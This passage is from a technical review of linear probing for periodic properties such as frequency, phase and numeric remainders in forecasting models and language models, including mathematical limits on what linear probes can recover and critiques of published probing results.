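# Linear accessibility of periodicity in neural representations: the probing evidence and its limits

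## What does it mean for a periodic property to be linearly accessible?

A quantity is linearly accessible at some point in a neural network if a weighted sum of the internal activations there, plus a constant, predicts it well on data not used to choose the weights. Researchers call this weighted sum a linear probe, and they fit probes to learn what a network computes between its input and its output.

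Results conflict for quantities that describe repetition, such as the frequency of a signal. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) find that spectral properties are among the hardest to recover from two forecasting models. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) recover frequency almost perfectly from seven networks of a different design.

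Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of network. A time-series foundation model, such as Chronos or TimesFM, is pretrained on many time series and can then forecast new ones without retraining. A prior-data fitted network, such as TabPFN for tables, is a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) that learns from a very large number of synthetic datasets. Given some examples from a new dataset, it predicts further points in a single pass, without being fitted to that dataset. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the periodic structure of interest is in how it represents whole numbers.

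### Hidden states, patches and pooling

Two inputs can serve as running examples. One is a noisy sine wave that completes four 64-step cycles over 256 time steps. The other is the number 137 in a text.

A network splits its input into units called tokens and assigns each token a vector. Each layer then uses the previous layer's vectors to compute a new vector of activations for each token, called a hidden state. A hidden state has 192 entries in the smallest of the nine forecasters that Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) study in *Dynamical Parameters*, and 8,192 in the largest of the Llama-2 language models that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probe in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*.

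Meta's Llama-3 tokenizer gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Convergent Evolution*. The number 137 therefore enters the model as one unit, with no visible digits. Fu and colleagues look for remainders in the number's embedding, the vector it receives before the first layer.

Forecasting models divide a series into tokens in different ways. The original Chronos turns each value into a token, while TimesFM uses a block of consecutive time steps, called a patch, as one token. With patches of 32 steps, the example wave becomes eight tokens, each covering half a cycle. No patch contains a full period, so the network must combine patches to determine the frequency reliably.

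Eight tokens yield eight hidden states per layer, but a probe usually takes one vector per input. The common solution is pooling, here by averaging the hidden states of all tokens, as Sharma and colleagues do. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) train a separate probe for each layer and token and also probe the average. Gurnee and Tegmark keep only the last token's state. The choice can affect the result, because a probe trained on the average cannot detect anything that varies from patch to patch and cancels out.

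### The probe

For a continuous property the probe is a regression. Let *h* be the hidden state for one input and *z* the true value of the property, say the number of cycles in the window. The probe predicts

ẑ = w · h + b,

and ridge regression chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ‖w‖². The penalty keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples could fit its training data perfectly and predict nothing else.

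The usual probe for a property that comes in classes is logistic regression. It computes one weighted sum per class, converts the sums into probabilities, and predicts the most probable class. For example, a probe for a number's remainder after division by 10 has ten classes, and the correct class for 137 is 7.

Fitting changes the probe's weights and leaves the network's weights fixed. The score then comes from held-out examples. Pandey and colleagues split their data 80/20. Yang and colleagues use three sets, fitting the probe on the first, selecting the layer and the penalty on the second, and scoring once on the third. Some of their models have twenty layers, and picking the best layer on the same data used for the final score would inflate that score.

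Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They attached probes to the layers of image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, which measure temperature at many locations without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, probe error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the deepest block they probed. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same labels that the network had learned to predict, whereas nobody trains a forecaster to output a frequency, so if frequency is readable from a forecaster's layers, it is a by-product of training.

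### The scores

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between predicted and true values, so it depends on the scale of the property. R² removes that dependence by dividing the mean squared error by the variance of the property and subtracting the result from 1. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and held-out scores can be negative. Correlation measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, so a probe can have a correlation of 1 even if its predictions spread only half as widely as the true values.

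The choice of score can reverse a comparison between properties. Suppose the number of cycles varies uniformly between 2 and 8 (variance 3) and a persistence coefficient varies uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9 (variance 0.03). A mean squared error of 0.03 then corresponds to an R² of 0.99 for the cycle count and zero for the coefficient.

A short, noisy history also limits what any method can recover. Yang and colleagues allow for this by dividing the probe's correlation by that of a statistical reference. They give the reference the form of the equation and the nuisance quantities, such as phase and noise level, none of which the forecaster receives. A ratio near 1 means that the probe does about as well as this better-informed reference does with the same history.

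For classes, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Macro-F1 computes, for each class, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class that the probe finds), and then averages over classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Cohen's kappa rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. With *T* equally common classes it is

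κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

Fu and colleagues use kappa to compare different values of *T* because an accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 0.5 for remainders modulo 10 but only 0.1 for odd versus even.

### The properties that "periodicity" covers

The example wave follows the equation

x_t = b + A sin(2πft + φ) + ε_t,

where *b* is the baseline, ε_t the noise at step *t*, and the remaining symbols each stand for a property that a probe could target.

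The coarsest property a probe can target is whether a cycle is present. Wiliński and colleagues generate constant series and sinusoids and train probes to distinguish them. A probe can do this without any information about the sinusoid's frequency.

Frequency, *f*, is the number of cycles per unit of time, and the period is its inverse. The example wave has a period of 64 steps and a frequency of 1/64 of a cycle per step. Yang and colleagues express frequency as the number of cycles in the observed window, which is 4 here, and fit a ridge probe to it. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each frequency as a class label. The tasks differ because a regression has to order the frequencies along a single direction, while a classifier only has to separate them.

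Phase, φ, is the position within the cycle at a reference moment, and amplitude, *A*, is the height of the wave's peak above its baseline. Phase matters a great deal in forecasting because two waves with the same frequency and opposite phases need opposite forecasts. Phase is an angle, so its largest and smallest values describe the same state, which makes it a poor target for a linear readout.

Seasonal dependence is a different idea, and involves no sine wave. In a seasonal autoregression each value depends on the value one period earlier:

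s_t = μ + ρ(s_{t−P} − μ) + η_t.

μ is the long-run mean, *P* is the period and η_t is a random shock. Hourly electricity demand behaves roughly like this, since demand at 6 p.m. resembles demand at 6 p.m. the day before. The target in Yang and colleagues' experiments is ρ, the strength of the dependence, so a good score is not evidence that a probe could recover *P*.

Periodic properties of whole numbers repeat along the number line rather than over time. Dividing 137 by 10 leaves a remainder of 7, so 137 is in the same residue class modulo 10 as 7, 17 and 27, and this class recurs every ten numbers. The remainder of 137 is 2 modulo 5 and 1 modulo 2. The remainder modulo 10 determines the other two, but neither alone determines it, so parity could be readable from a network's representations even if the last digit is not.

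A probe that succeeds on one of these targets may fail on the others. Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero (2026), in *Aionoscope*, a diagnostic test built from synthetic series, report hidden states that show whether a periodic component is present but do not let a linear probe recover its phase, amplitude or frequency. A claim that a model "represents periodicity" can therefore be checked only if it names the property.

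### Presence, accessibility and use

Discussions of probing often conflate three claims: that a hidden state contains some information, that a linear probe can extract it, and that the network uses it.

Presence is the weakest of these. Information about frequency is present if some function of the hidden state, however complicated, recovers it. The 256 values of the example wave already contain the frequency, up to the noise, and any layer that maps different inputs to different outputs preserves it. Alain and Bengio use the data processing inequality, a theorem about successive processing steps, to explain why later layers can keep or lose information about the input but cannot add any. They show that having information differs from being able to act on it by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the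 photograph would help a person react in time.

A network's hidden states can encode a periodic property without making it linearly accessible. Sharma and colleagues measured this difference in a prior-data fitted network with random, untrained weights. A small nonlinear network fitted to the hidden states recovered the frequency of a sine wave with an R² of at least 0.99, while a linear probe on the same states reached 0.18. After training, the linear probe reached 0.998. The untrained network already encoded frequency, and training made it linearly accessible.

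A network uses the frequency information in a hidden state if changing that information changes the forecast accordingly. Only an intervention can establish this, and Gurnee and Tegmark explain why a probe score cannot. They found that linear probes recover the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2 models. But a latitude probe could also do fairly well on a model that only had a separate feature for each country, by giving each feature a weight equal to that country's latitude. The probe would have learned those latitudes from the labels, and the model itself would not represent latitude.

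Two experiments on language models, reviewed by Belinkov, show that the difference between a property being accessible and being used matters in practice. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted hidden states along the gradient of a probe for grammatical number, and the model did better on sentences that test verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found, but removing a property with a high probe score did not always hurt performance much. A high score is therefore a good reason to suspect that the model uses a property, but it does not test whether the model does.

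Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between forming a linear representation and using it in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They add that a claim about either is testable only once it specifies a model, a location in the model, a property and a dataset. "A ridge probe on layer 12 of TimesFM 2.5 recovers the cycle count of sine waves with two to eight cycles in 256 steps" meets that standard if it comes with a threshold for success, whereas "TimesFM represents frequency" is not specific enough.

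### What a failed probe shows

A low probe score shows only that a particular readout, at a particular layer, with a particular pooling method and amount of training data, did not recover a particular version of the target. Belinkov documents that earlier work often took a low score as a sign that the network does not represent the property. The untrained network in Sharma and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample, since its linear R² was 0.18 but nonlinear recovery was near-perfect.

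A linear probe can fail to find a property for several reasons. The property might have a curved arrangement that no weighted sum can recover, as happens with angles and can happen with remainders. Pooling might have averaged it away, or noise might have made it undetectable by any method. The result also depends on how the target is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the first linear probes tested whether a disc was black or white and reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Linear probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

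A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. The layers above the probe are nonlinear, so they can extract information from a hidden state that a weighted sum cannot. If a probe for the last digit of numbers such as 137 performs at chance on the embeddings, the model may still compute the last digit in later layers. High scores need to be compared with those of probes on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network before they count as evidence that training made the property readable.

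## Why can a linear probe miss a periodic quantity that is there?

A linear probe can only recover a property that changes in proportion to the hidden state's position along some direction. Many periodic properties do not, even when the state specifies them completely. The next four cases are mathematical derivations, not experiments. They assume noise-free states and unlimited data unless stated otherwise, so their scores are upper bounds for real linear probes.

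### Frequency in the raw signal

Consider a set of waves x_t = sin(2πft + φ), where the frequency *f* differs between series and the phase φ is uniformly random and independent of *f*. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe for *f* directly to the 256 values of each series, with no network in between. At any step and any frequency, the values average to zero across series, because every phase has an opposite phase that flips the sign of the value. Each value therefore has zero covariance with frequency:

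Cov(x_t, f) = E[f · E(x_t | f)] − E[f] · E[x_t] = 0.

A weighted sum of values that are all uncorrelated with *f* is also uncorrelated with *f*, so the best R² a linear probe can achieve is 0. More data or a longer window would not help, and neither would pooling or any other linear step before the probe.

Products of two values do carry the frequency:

x_t · x_{t+τ} = ½ cos(2πfτ) − ½ cos(4πft + 2πfτ + 2φ).

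The second term depends on the phase and averages to zero, which leaves ½ cos(2πfτ). At a lag τ of 16 steps, this average falls steadily from 0.35 for a wave with two cycles in 256 steps, through 0 for the example wave with four, to −0.5 for a wave with eight. If the number of cycles is uniform between 2 and 8, a linear probe that receives only this average reaches an R² of 0.98. So a layer that multiplies pairs of values and averages the products can make frequency linearly accessible even when a linear probe couldn't read it from the input.

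The slope of a trend needs no such step. Its least-squares estimate,

β = Σ(t − t̄) x_t / Σ(t − t̄)²,

is already a weighted sum of the input. With 256 steps and noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error of this estimate is below 0.001 per step. A model that merely copied its input would therefore make trend easy to read and frequency impossible, so a gap between the two in a real forecaster may partly reflect how much computation each property requires.

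The linear probe's zero result for frequency depends on the phase being random. If every wave starts at phase zero, the value at step *t* is sin(2πft), which varies with frequency, and a linear probe on the raw input can use that variation.

### Phase and the wrap-around

Suppose a hidden state encodes the phase φ exactly, as the two numbers cos φ and sin φ. In this circular representation, the two numbers are the coordinates of a point that goes around a circle once per cycle of the wave.

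Let the probe's target be the angle itself, uniform between −π and π. The cosine does not help, because it is the same for φ and −φ. The best linear prediction turns out to be 2 sin φ. The covariance of φ with sin φ is 1, the variance of sin φ is ½ and the variance of φ is π²/3, so

R² = 1² / (½ · π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

The probe's largest errors are near the wrap-around. Phases of 170° and −170° are only 20° apart on the circle, but the probe has to output values 340° apart. It predicts about 20° and −20°, an error of 150° in each case.

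A richer hidden state helps only slowly. Suppose that it also holds the harmonics cos kφ and sin kφ for every *k* up to *K*. The angle has the Fourier series

φ = 2 (sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …),

and its terms are uncorrelated with each other, so their contributions to R² add up:

R² = (6/π²) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/K²).

Two harmonics give 0.76 and ten give 0.94. Reaching 0.99 takes 61 harmonics, although the first two numbers already determined the phase.

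Changing the targets to cos φ and sin φ solves the problem. Linear probes for both reach an R² of 1, and the two-argument arctangent turns their outputs back into an angle. Statisticians treat angular data in the same way. *Nonparametric regression for a circular response with error-in-covariate* (2025) estimates the mean sine and the mean cosine separately, then takes the angle of the resulting point. *Adaptive estimation for nonparametric circular regression with errors in variables* (2025) measures the gap between two angles as 1 minus the cosine of their difference. This equals half the squared straight-line distance between the two points on the unit circle, so ordinary least squares on the two coordinates treats 170° and −170° as close.

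The wrap-around at ±180° matters only if the data include angles near it. *IP-GNO* (2026) describes a network that estimates voltages and voltage angles in electricity grids. Predicting sines and cosines gave a mean angle error of 0.0748°, against 0.0711° for predicting the angle directly. This difference is within the variation between training runs, probably because the angles stayed far from ±180°. If phases are uniform within 45° of zero, a linear probe for the raw angle reaches an R² of 0.999.

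Pooling can be a bigger problem than the choice of target. Each patch in the example covers half a cycle of the wave, so the phase at the start of a patch alternates between φ and φ + 180°. If every patch's hidden state represented its starting phase perfectly as a point on the circle, the average over the eight patches would be zero, and no probe, linear or not, could recover the phase from it.

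### Frequency or period as the target

Frequency and period carry the same information but are not equally accessible to a linear probe.

Suppose one direction in the hidden state holds the frequency exactly, and frequency is uniform between 0.5 and 5 cycles per unit of time. A linear probe for frequency has an R² of 1. For the period, 1/*f*, the quantities needed are

Cov(f, 1/f) = 1 − 2.75 × 0.512 = −0.407, Var(f) = 1.688, Var(1/f) = 0.138,

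and the R² is 0.407² / (1.688 × 0.138) ≈ 0.71. The best straight line predicts a period of 1.05 for the slowest wave, whose true period is 2, and a slightly negative period for the fastest. The logarithm of frequency is less curved over this range, and its R² is 0.93.

The score for the period depends only on the ratio of the highest to the lowest frequency. The score is 0.88 for a fourfold range, such as two to eight cycles per window, and 0.28 for a hundredfold range. Two experiments on the same network could therefore report quite different scores because one probed for the frequency and the other for the period, or because one used a wider range. If a network instead stores the period along a straight line, the probe for frequency will score lower.

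### Remainders on a circle

Suppose a hidden state represents each whole number as a point on a circle, at an angle of 36*r* degrees, where *r* is the remainder after dividing the number by 10. The number 137 has remainder 7, so it lies at 252°.

If a model represents a number's last digit as one of ten evenly spaced points on a unit circle, a ten-way linear probe can read the digit perfectly. When each class's weights are the coordinates of its point, the correct class always scores highest. For 137, class 7 scores 1, classes 6 and 8 score cos 36° ≈ 0.81, and the others score less.

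A linear probe for parity also fails on the same circle. Odd and even remainders alternate around it, and a straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so the line can only separate one unbroken arc from the rest. Such an arc contains at most one more odd point than even points, so the best line classifies six of the ten points correctly. Logistic regression performs only at chance, because the odd points and the even points both average to the centre of the circle, and the loss is therefore lowest when all the weights are zero.

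A linear probe also fails to recover the remainder modulo 5, for a similar reason. Each class modulo 5 contains two remainders modulo 10, such as 2 and 7, that lie at opposite points of the circle, so each of the five classes also averages to the centre. A linear probe can therefore recover the remainder modulo 10 perfectly while linear probes for parity and for the remainder modulo 5 do no better than guessing.

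Parity needs its own component that repeats every two numbers, such as a coordinate that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. If the hidden state has that coordinate and a separate five-point circle for the remainder modulo 5, linear probes succeed for moduli 2, 5 and 10. The ten combinations of parity and remainder form the corners of a pentagonal prism, and a plane can separate any one corner from the others.

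Larger moduli also place the classes closer together on the circle. With ten classes, the correct class scores 0.19 higher than its neighbours, but with a hundred it scores only 0.002 higher. The classes are still linearly separable, but a little noise is enough to mix them up.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some properties occupy several dimensions only because a researcher has grouped independent quantities together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a feature needs more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude. A code with a separate direction for each dog breed has parts that are never active together.

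A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are not independent. The cosine and sine of a random phase are uncorrelated, but a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0. Rotating the axes does not remove this dependence because a rotated circle looks the same.

Whether to call such a feature linear depends partly on the definition. Lee and colleagues count circular features as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, the claim that every feature a network uses is a single direction. Engels and colleagues call them linear because they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but nonlinear in that one direction is not enough to represent them. For probing, the subspace is the relevant property. To find the circles that language models form for days of the week, Engels and colleagues fit a "circular probe". For day number α, it predicts cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7) from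 the hidden state, so it is an ordinary linear probe with two outputs.

A quantity can be linearly accessible even if the hidden states do not form a flat shape. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two random coordinates through fixed cosine functions and then through a small network. With about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly even when the network was untrained. In a version with 1,024 units, the hidden states formed a saddle in the untrained network and a flat plane after training with a penalty on large weights.

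To distinguish the two, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression backwards, predicting the hidden state from the property. The R² was 0.99 for the trained network and about 0.2 for the untrained one. But the backward test has the same problem with angles as the forward one. If the hidden state consists only of cos φ and sin φ, the raw angle explains just 3/π² ≈ 0.30 of its variance, while the two coordinates together explain all of it. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a property encoded faithfully along a curve scores low.

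A probe can also fail when the property has its own direction. A network may store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Other features then interfere with the readout, and Kutluozen and colleagues note that a probe may therefore not recover a property even if it is represented linearly.

### The argument over nonlinear probes

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could learn the jump in the angle, the curve of 1/*f* and the alternation of odd and even. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes an information-theoretic argument for nonlinear probes that Pimentel and colleagues made in 2020. A probe that can use more kinds of structure gives a better estimate of how much information the hidden state contains.

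Hewitt and Liang objected in 2019 that a flexible probe may learn the task itself. For example, a probe that can multiply values and average the products will recover frequency from the raw signal without using the network. A high score from such a probe would show only that the information is present.

An experiment on models of molecules and materials shows that a nonlinear probe can recover information that a linear probe misses. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) removed from the hidden states everything that a linear fit on chemical composition could predict, then probed for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression scored an R² of about −0.003, as intended, but boosted decision trees scored between 0.68 and 0.95. The paper treats the trees' scores as inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of test. However, the trees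 were detecting nonlinear traces of composition that the linear removal had left behind, so the information was still present but no longer linearly accessible.

In other cases, the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe changes the scores but not the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports probes for direction, angle and orientation in language models and vision-language models. Nonlinear probes were more accurate overall, but both kinds ranked the two models compared in the same order, and their accuracy rose and fell over the same layers. These probes were classifiers, which do not have to reproduce the jump where a raw angle wraps around.

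It is risky to infer from a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes that a network represents a periodic property nonlinearly. Researchers often interpret probe gaps this way, as *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) does. If the hidden state is exactly (cos φ, sin φ), a sufficiently flexible probe for the raw angle would approach an R² of 1, while a linear one would reach only 0.61. This gap comes entirely from choosing the raw angle as the target, since linear probes recover cos φ and sin φ without error.

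Lee and Kondor (2026) argue in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that a family of probes should not depend on the particular coordinates of a hidden state, because those coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose two language models give identical outputs on every input, and each computes its outputs from its last hidden state by a linear map. Under mild conditions, an invertible linear map plus a shift then turns one model's last hidden states into the other's. If a probe in the family reads a property in one set of coordinates, the family should therefore contain an equivalent probe for the other set.

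They also require the family to have a limited number of free coefficients, and prove that only the families of polynomials up to a fixed degree satisfy both conditions. Linear probes are the family of degree 1. Quadratic probes, which add squares and products of activations, are the family of degree 2.

Lee and Kondor tested whether this matters in practice by changing the coordinates of hidden states from a small language model, Pythia-70m, in 20 random ways and retraining each probe every time. The linear probe had a mean AUROC of 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 across the changes. The full quadratic probe had a mean of 0.985 and a standard deviation of 0.004, but a small neural network had a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

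The polynomial degree also measures how far a property is from being linearly accessible. Any polynomial of degree *K* in cos φ and sin φ is a sum of harmonics up to *K*, so the earlier formula gives the ceiling on how well it can fit the raw angle. The same kind of calculation gives the other ceilings here.

| What the hidden state holds | Target | Best R², degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
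|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos φ and sin φ | raw phase angle | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| frequency, uniform on 0.5 to 5 | period | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| remainder modulo 10, on a circle | parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lee and Kondor tested the pattern in the last row directly. They placed 2*N* points on a circle with alternating labels, for every *N* from 2 to 8. Probes of degree *N* − 1 were at chance, and probes of degree *N* reached an accuracy of at least 0.985. The parity example has ten points, so it corresponds to *N* = 5.

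Parity is much harder to read from a number line than from a circle. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* proves that a polynomial in one variable whose sign tracks parity over *m* consecutive integers must have at least *m* − 2 roots. If a hidden state held only the size of each number from 0 to 999, a polynomial probe for parity would therefore need a degree of at least 998.

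An intermediate score can also be a sign that the target is a product of encoded quantities, which a linear probe cannot compute. In another test, Lee and Kondor probed for the area of a rectangle from hidden states that encoded its width and height. Linear probes reached an R² of 0.853 and quadratic ones 1.000. With both sides uniform between 0 and 1, the highest R² a linear probe can reach is exactly 6/7, or about 0.857, so the linear probe did nearly as well as any weighted sum could. Someone who saw only the 0.853 might have attributed the shortfall to noise.

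Polynomial probes also have drawbacks. A full quadratic probe on 1,024 activations has 525,825 coefficients, and Lee and Kondor did not have the computing resources to train one that large, or even one on 768 activations. When they trained full quadratic probes on 60 scores to detect whether a subject and verb agree in number, the AUROC was at least 0.995 on the training data but only 0.82 to 0.87 on new data. A restricted version, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part, reached 0.90 to 0.96. Their argument about coordinates is also exact only for the last layer. They expect that middle layers, which many probing studies examine, may have different symmetries.

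For the periodic properties in the table, choosing a better target for a linear probe works at least as well as using a nonlinear probe. Two linear probes recover the phase exactly, which no polynomial probe for the raw angle can do, and a ten-way linear probe followed by a lookup table recovers parity from the circle. But choosing the target requires the researcher to guess how the network arranges the property. A nonlinear probe doesn't require this guess, so it is useful for searching. If it clearly beats the linear probe on held-out data, the next step is to look for a target or a set of coordinates that lets a linear probe do as well.

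## What do probes recover about periodicity from forecasting models?

In most tested forecasting models, linear probes can detect from the hidden states whether a series contains a cycle. The properties of that cycle are harder to recover, and results differ most for frequency, which is the easiest of 34 properties to recover in one study and among the hardest in two others. Nearly all the evidence comes from synthetic series, because researchers know the true frequency or phase for certain only when they generate the signal themselves.

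### Detecting a cycle

The earliest evidence was visual. When Goswami and colleagues introduced the time-series model MOMENT in 2024, they plotted its embeddings of synthetic sine waves. The plots suggested that the model had learned some properties that people can recognise. Such plots have no held-out score, so they cannot show how accurately a readout would recover a property from new series.

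Wiliński and colleagues, two of whom had also developed MOMENT, followed up with linear probes in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*. They used MOMENT-Large, a 24-layer version of the model, which learned by filling in missing patches. For every layer and patch, they trained a probe to separate flat series from sinusoids by maximising Fisher's criterion,

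J = (μ_s − μ_c)² / (σ_s² + σ_c²),

where μ is the mean of a class, σ² is its variance, and the subscripts stand for sinusoidal and constant. The criterion is large when the two classes are far apart relative to their spread.

Flat and sinusoidal series became separable only at certain layers and patches, and distinguishing them required patches from the entire series. The first and last patches were enough to distinguish rising from falling trends. The researchers found no specific location where MOMENT distinguishes amplitudes. They suggest this is because the model normalises each series before processing it, which removes most differences in scale.

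These results do not show how well the probes worked, because Wiliński and colleagues give no probe accuracies and report separability as heat maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A criterion that ranged from 0.1 to 0.2 would look the same on such a map as one that ranged from 10 to 1,000. They also computed the final values from the probe's predicted classes instead of the true classes, so a misclassified series does not necessarily lower the score.

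The task may also have been very easy. According to the parameter ranges in the appendix, every sinusoid had an amplitude of 50 and a period of 128 steps, with no phase term and no noise, although the paper's example plots include other frequencies. If so, the sinusoids differed only in vertical offset, which normalisation removes, and the probes may have separated little more than two fixed inputs.

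Yang and colleagues ran a harder test and scored it on held-out data. They generated series from thirteen equations, including a sine wave, a damped sine wave, a seasonal autoregression, a linear trend and a random walk. The sine waves completed two to eight cycles and varied in amplitude, phase and noise. A linear classifier then used the hidden state at the last position of each series to predict which equation generated it.

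Seven of the nine forecasting models averaged between 0.94 and 0.97 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. Moirai averaged 0.91, and TTM-R2, the smallest model with 805,000 weights, averaged 0.76. The classifiers labelled at most 1% of random walks as sine waves for any model, even though a random walk can drift up and down like a slow cycle.

Detection also works when several signals overlap. *Aionoscope* covers 37 systems, including forecasters, models trained to produce general-purpose representations, and image models that receive the series as a picture. Each series contains one to three of 14 components, such as a sine wave, a square wave, a trend, noise or a spike. Linear probes on pooled hidden states predicted which components were present, with an average AUROC above 0.90 for 32 of the 37 systems.

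### Comparing frequency with other parameters

Pandey and colleagues moved from detecting signals to measuring their parameters. They generated seven kinds of series and trained linear probes on the pooled hidden states of Chronos and MOMENT. Two of the seven kinds are periodic. The "spectral" series are sums of sinusoids,

x_t = Σ a_j sin(2πf_j t + φ_j) + ε_t,

with a varying number of components and random phases. The "time-warped" series start as a single sinusoid, which the researchers then stretch in some places and compress in others. The warp leaves the number of cycles in the window unchanged, but the distance between peaks varies.

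The other five kinds are a first-order autoregression (where each value depends on the previous one), a random walk with drift, a linear trend, a sudden shift in level and a sudden shift in variance. Probes had low errors for the autoregressive coefficient, the trend slope and the level shift, and higher errors for the two periodic kinds. Most errors fell until about the second layer and then levelled off, but those for the variance shift kept falling in deeper layers. Chronos had lower errors than MOMENT for every kind of series.

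Pandey and colleagues conclude that spectral and time-warping properties are the least linearly accessible. Their error measure does not support this ranking well. They use the raw mean squared error, which depends on the units of the target, and describe no rescaling of the targets. A probe that always guesses the mean would have the following errors if each parameter varied uniformly over its full range:

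| Parameter | Range | Error from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 to 0.5 cycles per step | 0.02 |
| Autoregressive coefficient | −1 to 1 | 0.33 |
| Phase | 0 to 2π | 3.29 |
| Time of a level shift | 1 to 256 steps | about 5,460 |

A useless probe for frequency would therefore have a lower error than a fairly good probe for the autoregressive coefficient. A linear probe that also predicts the raw phase angle would have an error of at least π²/3 − 2 ≈ 1.29, even from hidden states that hold exactly cos φ and sin φ. The error Pandey and colleagues define also sums the squared errors of all parameters, which raises the total for types of series with many parameters.

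Sums of sinusoids pose another difficulty, because swapping the two components changes the order of the labels but not the series. Unless the labels follow a rule, such as listing the lowest frequency first, no method can determine which frequency to output first. With two interchangeable components, the best prediction for each is the average of the two frequencies, which caps R² at 0.5. Pandey and colleagues do not describe an ordering rule. They also normalise each spectral series to unit variance, so the amplitude of a single sinusoid can be recovered only from its ratio to the noise.

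Comparing the same parameter across layers or models avoids the problem of units, so the advantage of Chronos over MOMENT is better supported than the ranking of properties. Two-dimensional maps of the hidden states give the ranking some support, because series with similar trend slopes or autoregressive coefficients lie close together in them, while the periodic series form tangled fragments. But the maps were made with UMAP, a nonlinear method that can distort distances, and they don't measure linear accessibility.

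### Mixed signals

Pandey and colleagues report in their abstract that probes perform worse when two kinds of signal are combined, which they interpret as interference. In their results section, they instead emphasise that the embeddings combine almost additively. In most layers, the sum of the pooled hidden states of two separate signals had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the hidden state of the combined signal. The main exception was a spectral signal combined with a level shift.

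The two findings are compatible. Suppose that the hidden state of the combination is exactly *h*₁ + *h*₂, and that a probe trained on the first signal alone predicts w · h₁ + b. Applied to the combination, it gives

w · (h₁ + h₂) + b = (w · h₁ + b) + w · h₂.

The last term is an error that the second signal introduces, even though the embeddings add perfectly. If w · h₂ is the same for every series, refitting the constant *b* would remove the error. If w · h₂ varies with the second signal, the two signals interfere in this readout. Pandey and colleagues kept the probes fixed when they moved from single to combined signals, so their test cannot distinguish the two cases.

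The cosine similarities are also weaker evidence of additivity than they look, because pooled hidden states often share a large common component. Suppose each state is a shared vector plus an unrelated deviation one tenth as long. The sum of any two would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with a third, whatever the signals were. A comparison with unrelated series would reveal this, but Pandey and colleagues do not describe one. They do report relative distances, and it is these distances that distinguish the combination of a spectral signal with a level shift.

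*Aionoscope* tests mixtures more cleanly because it trains new probes for each number of components. The best system, MantisV2, had a mean R² of 0.78 for continuous properties when series contained one or two components, and 0.51 when they contained three. For Chronos-2, the scores were 0.39 and 0.31. Mixtures therefore reduce linear accessibility even when probes are retrained for them. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since overlapping signals are harder for any method to measure.

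### Frequency, amplitude and phase separately

*Aionoscope* has 34 continuous targets in addition to its 14 component labels, such as the slope of a trend, the time of a spike and the frequency of a wave. Each target applies only to series that contain its component. With three components per series, about 21% of series contain a sine wave, so the probe for its frequency is trained on about 14,000 of the 65,536 training examples. Scores come from ten validation sets, each as large as the training set.

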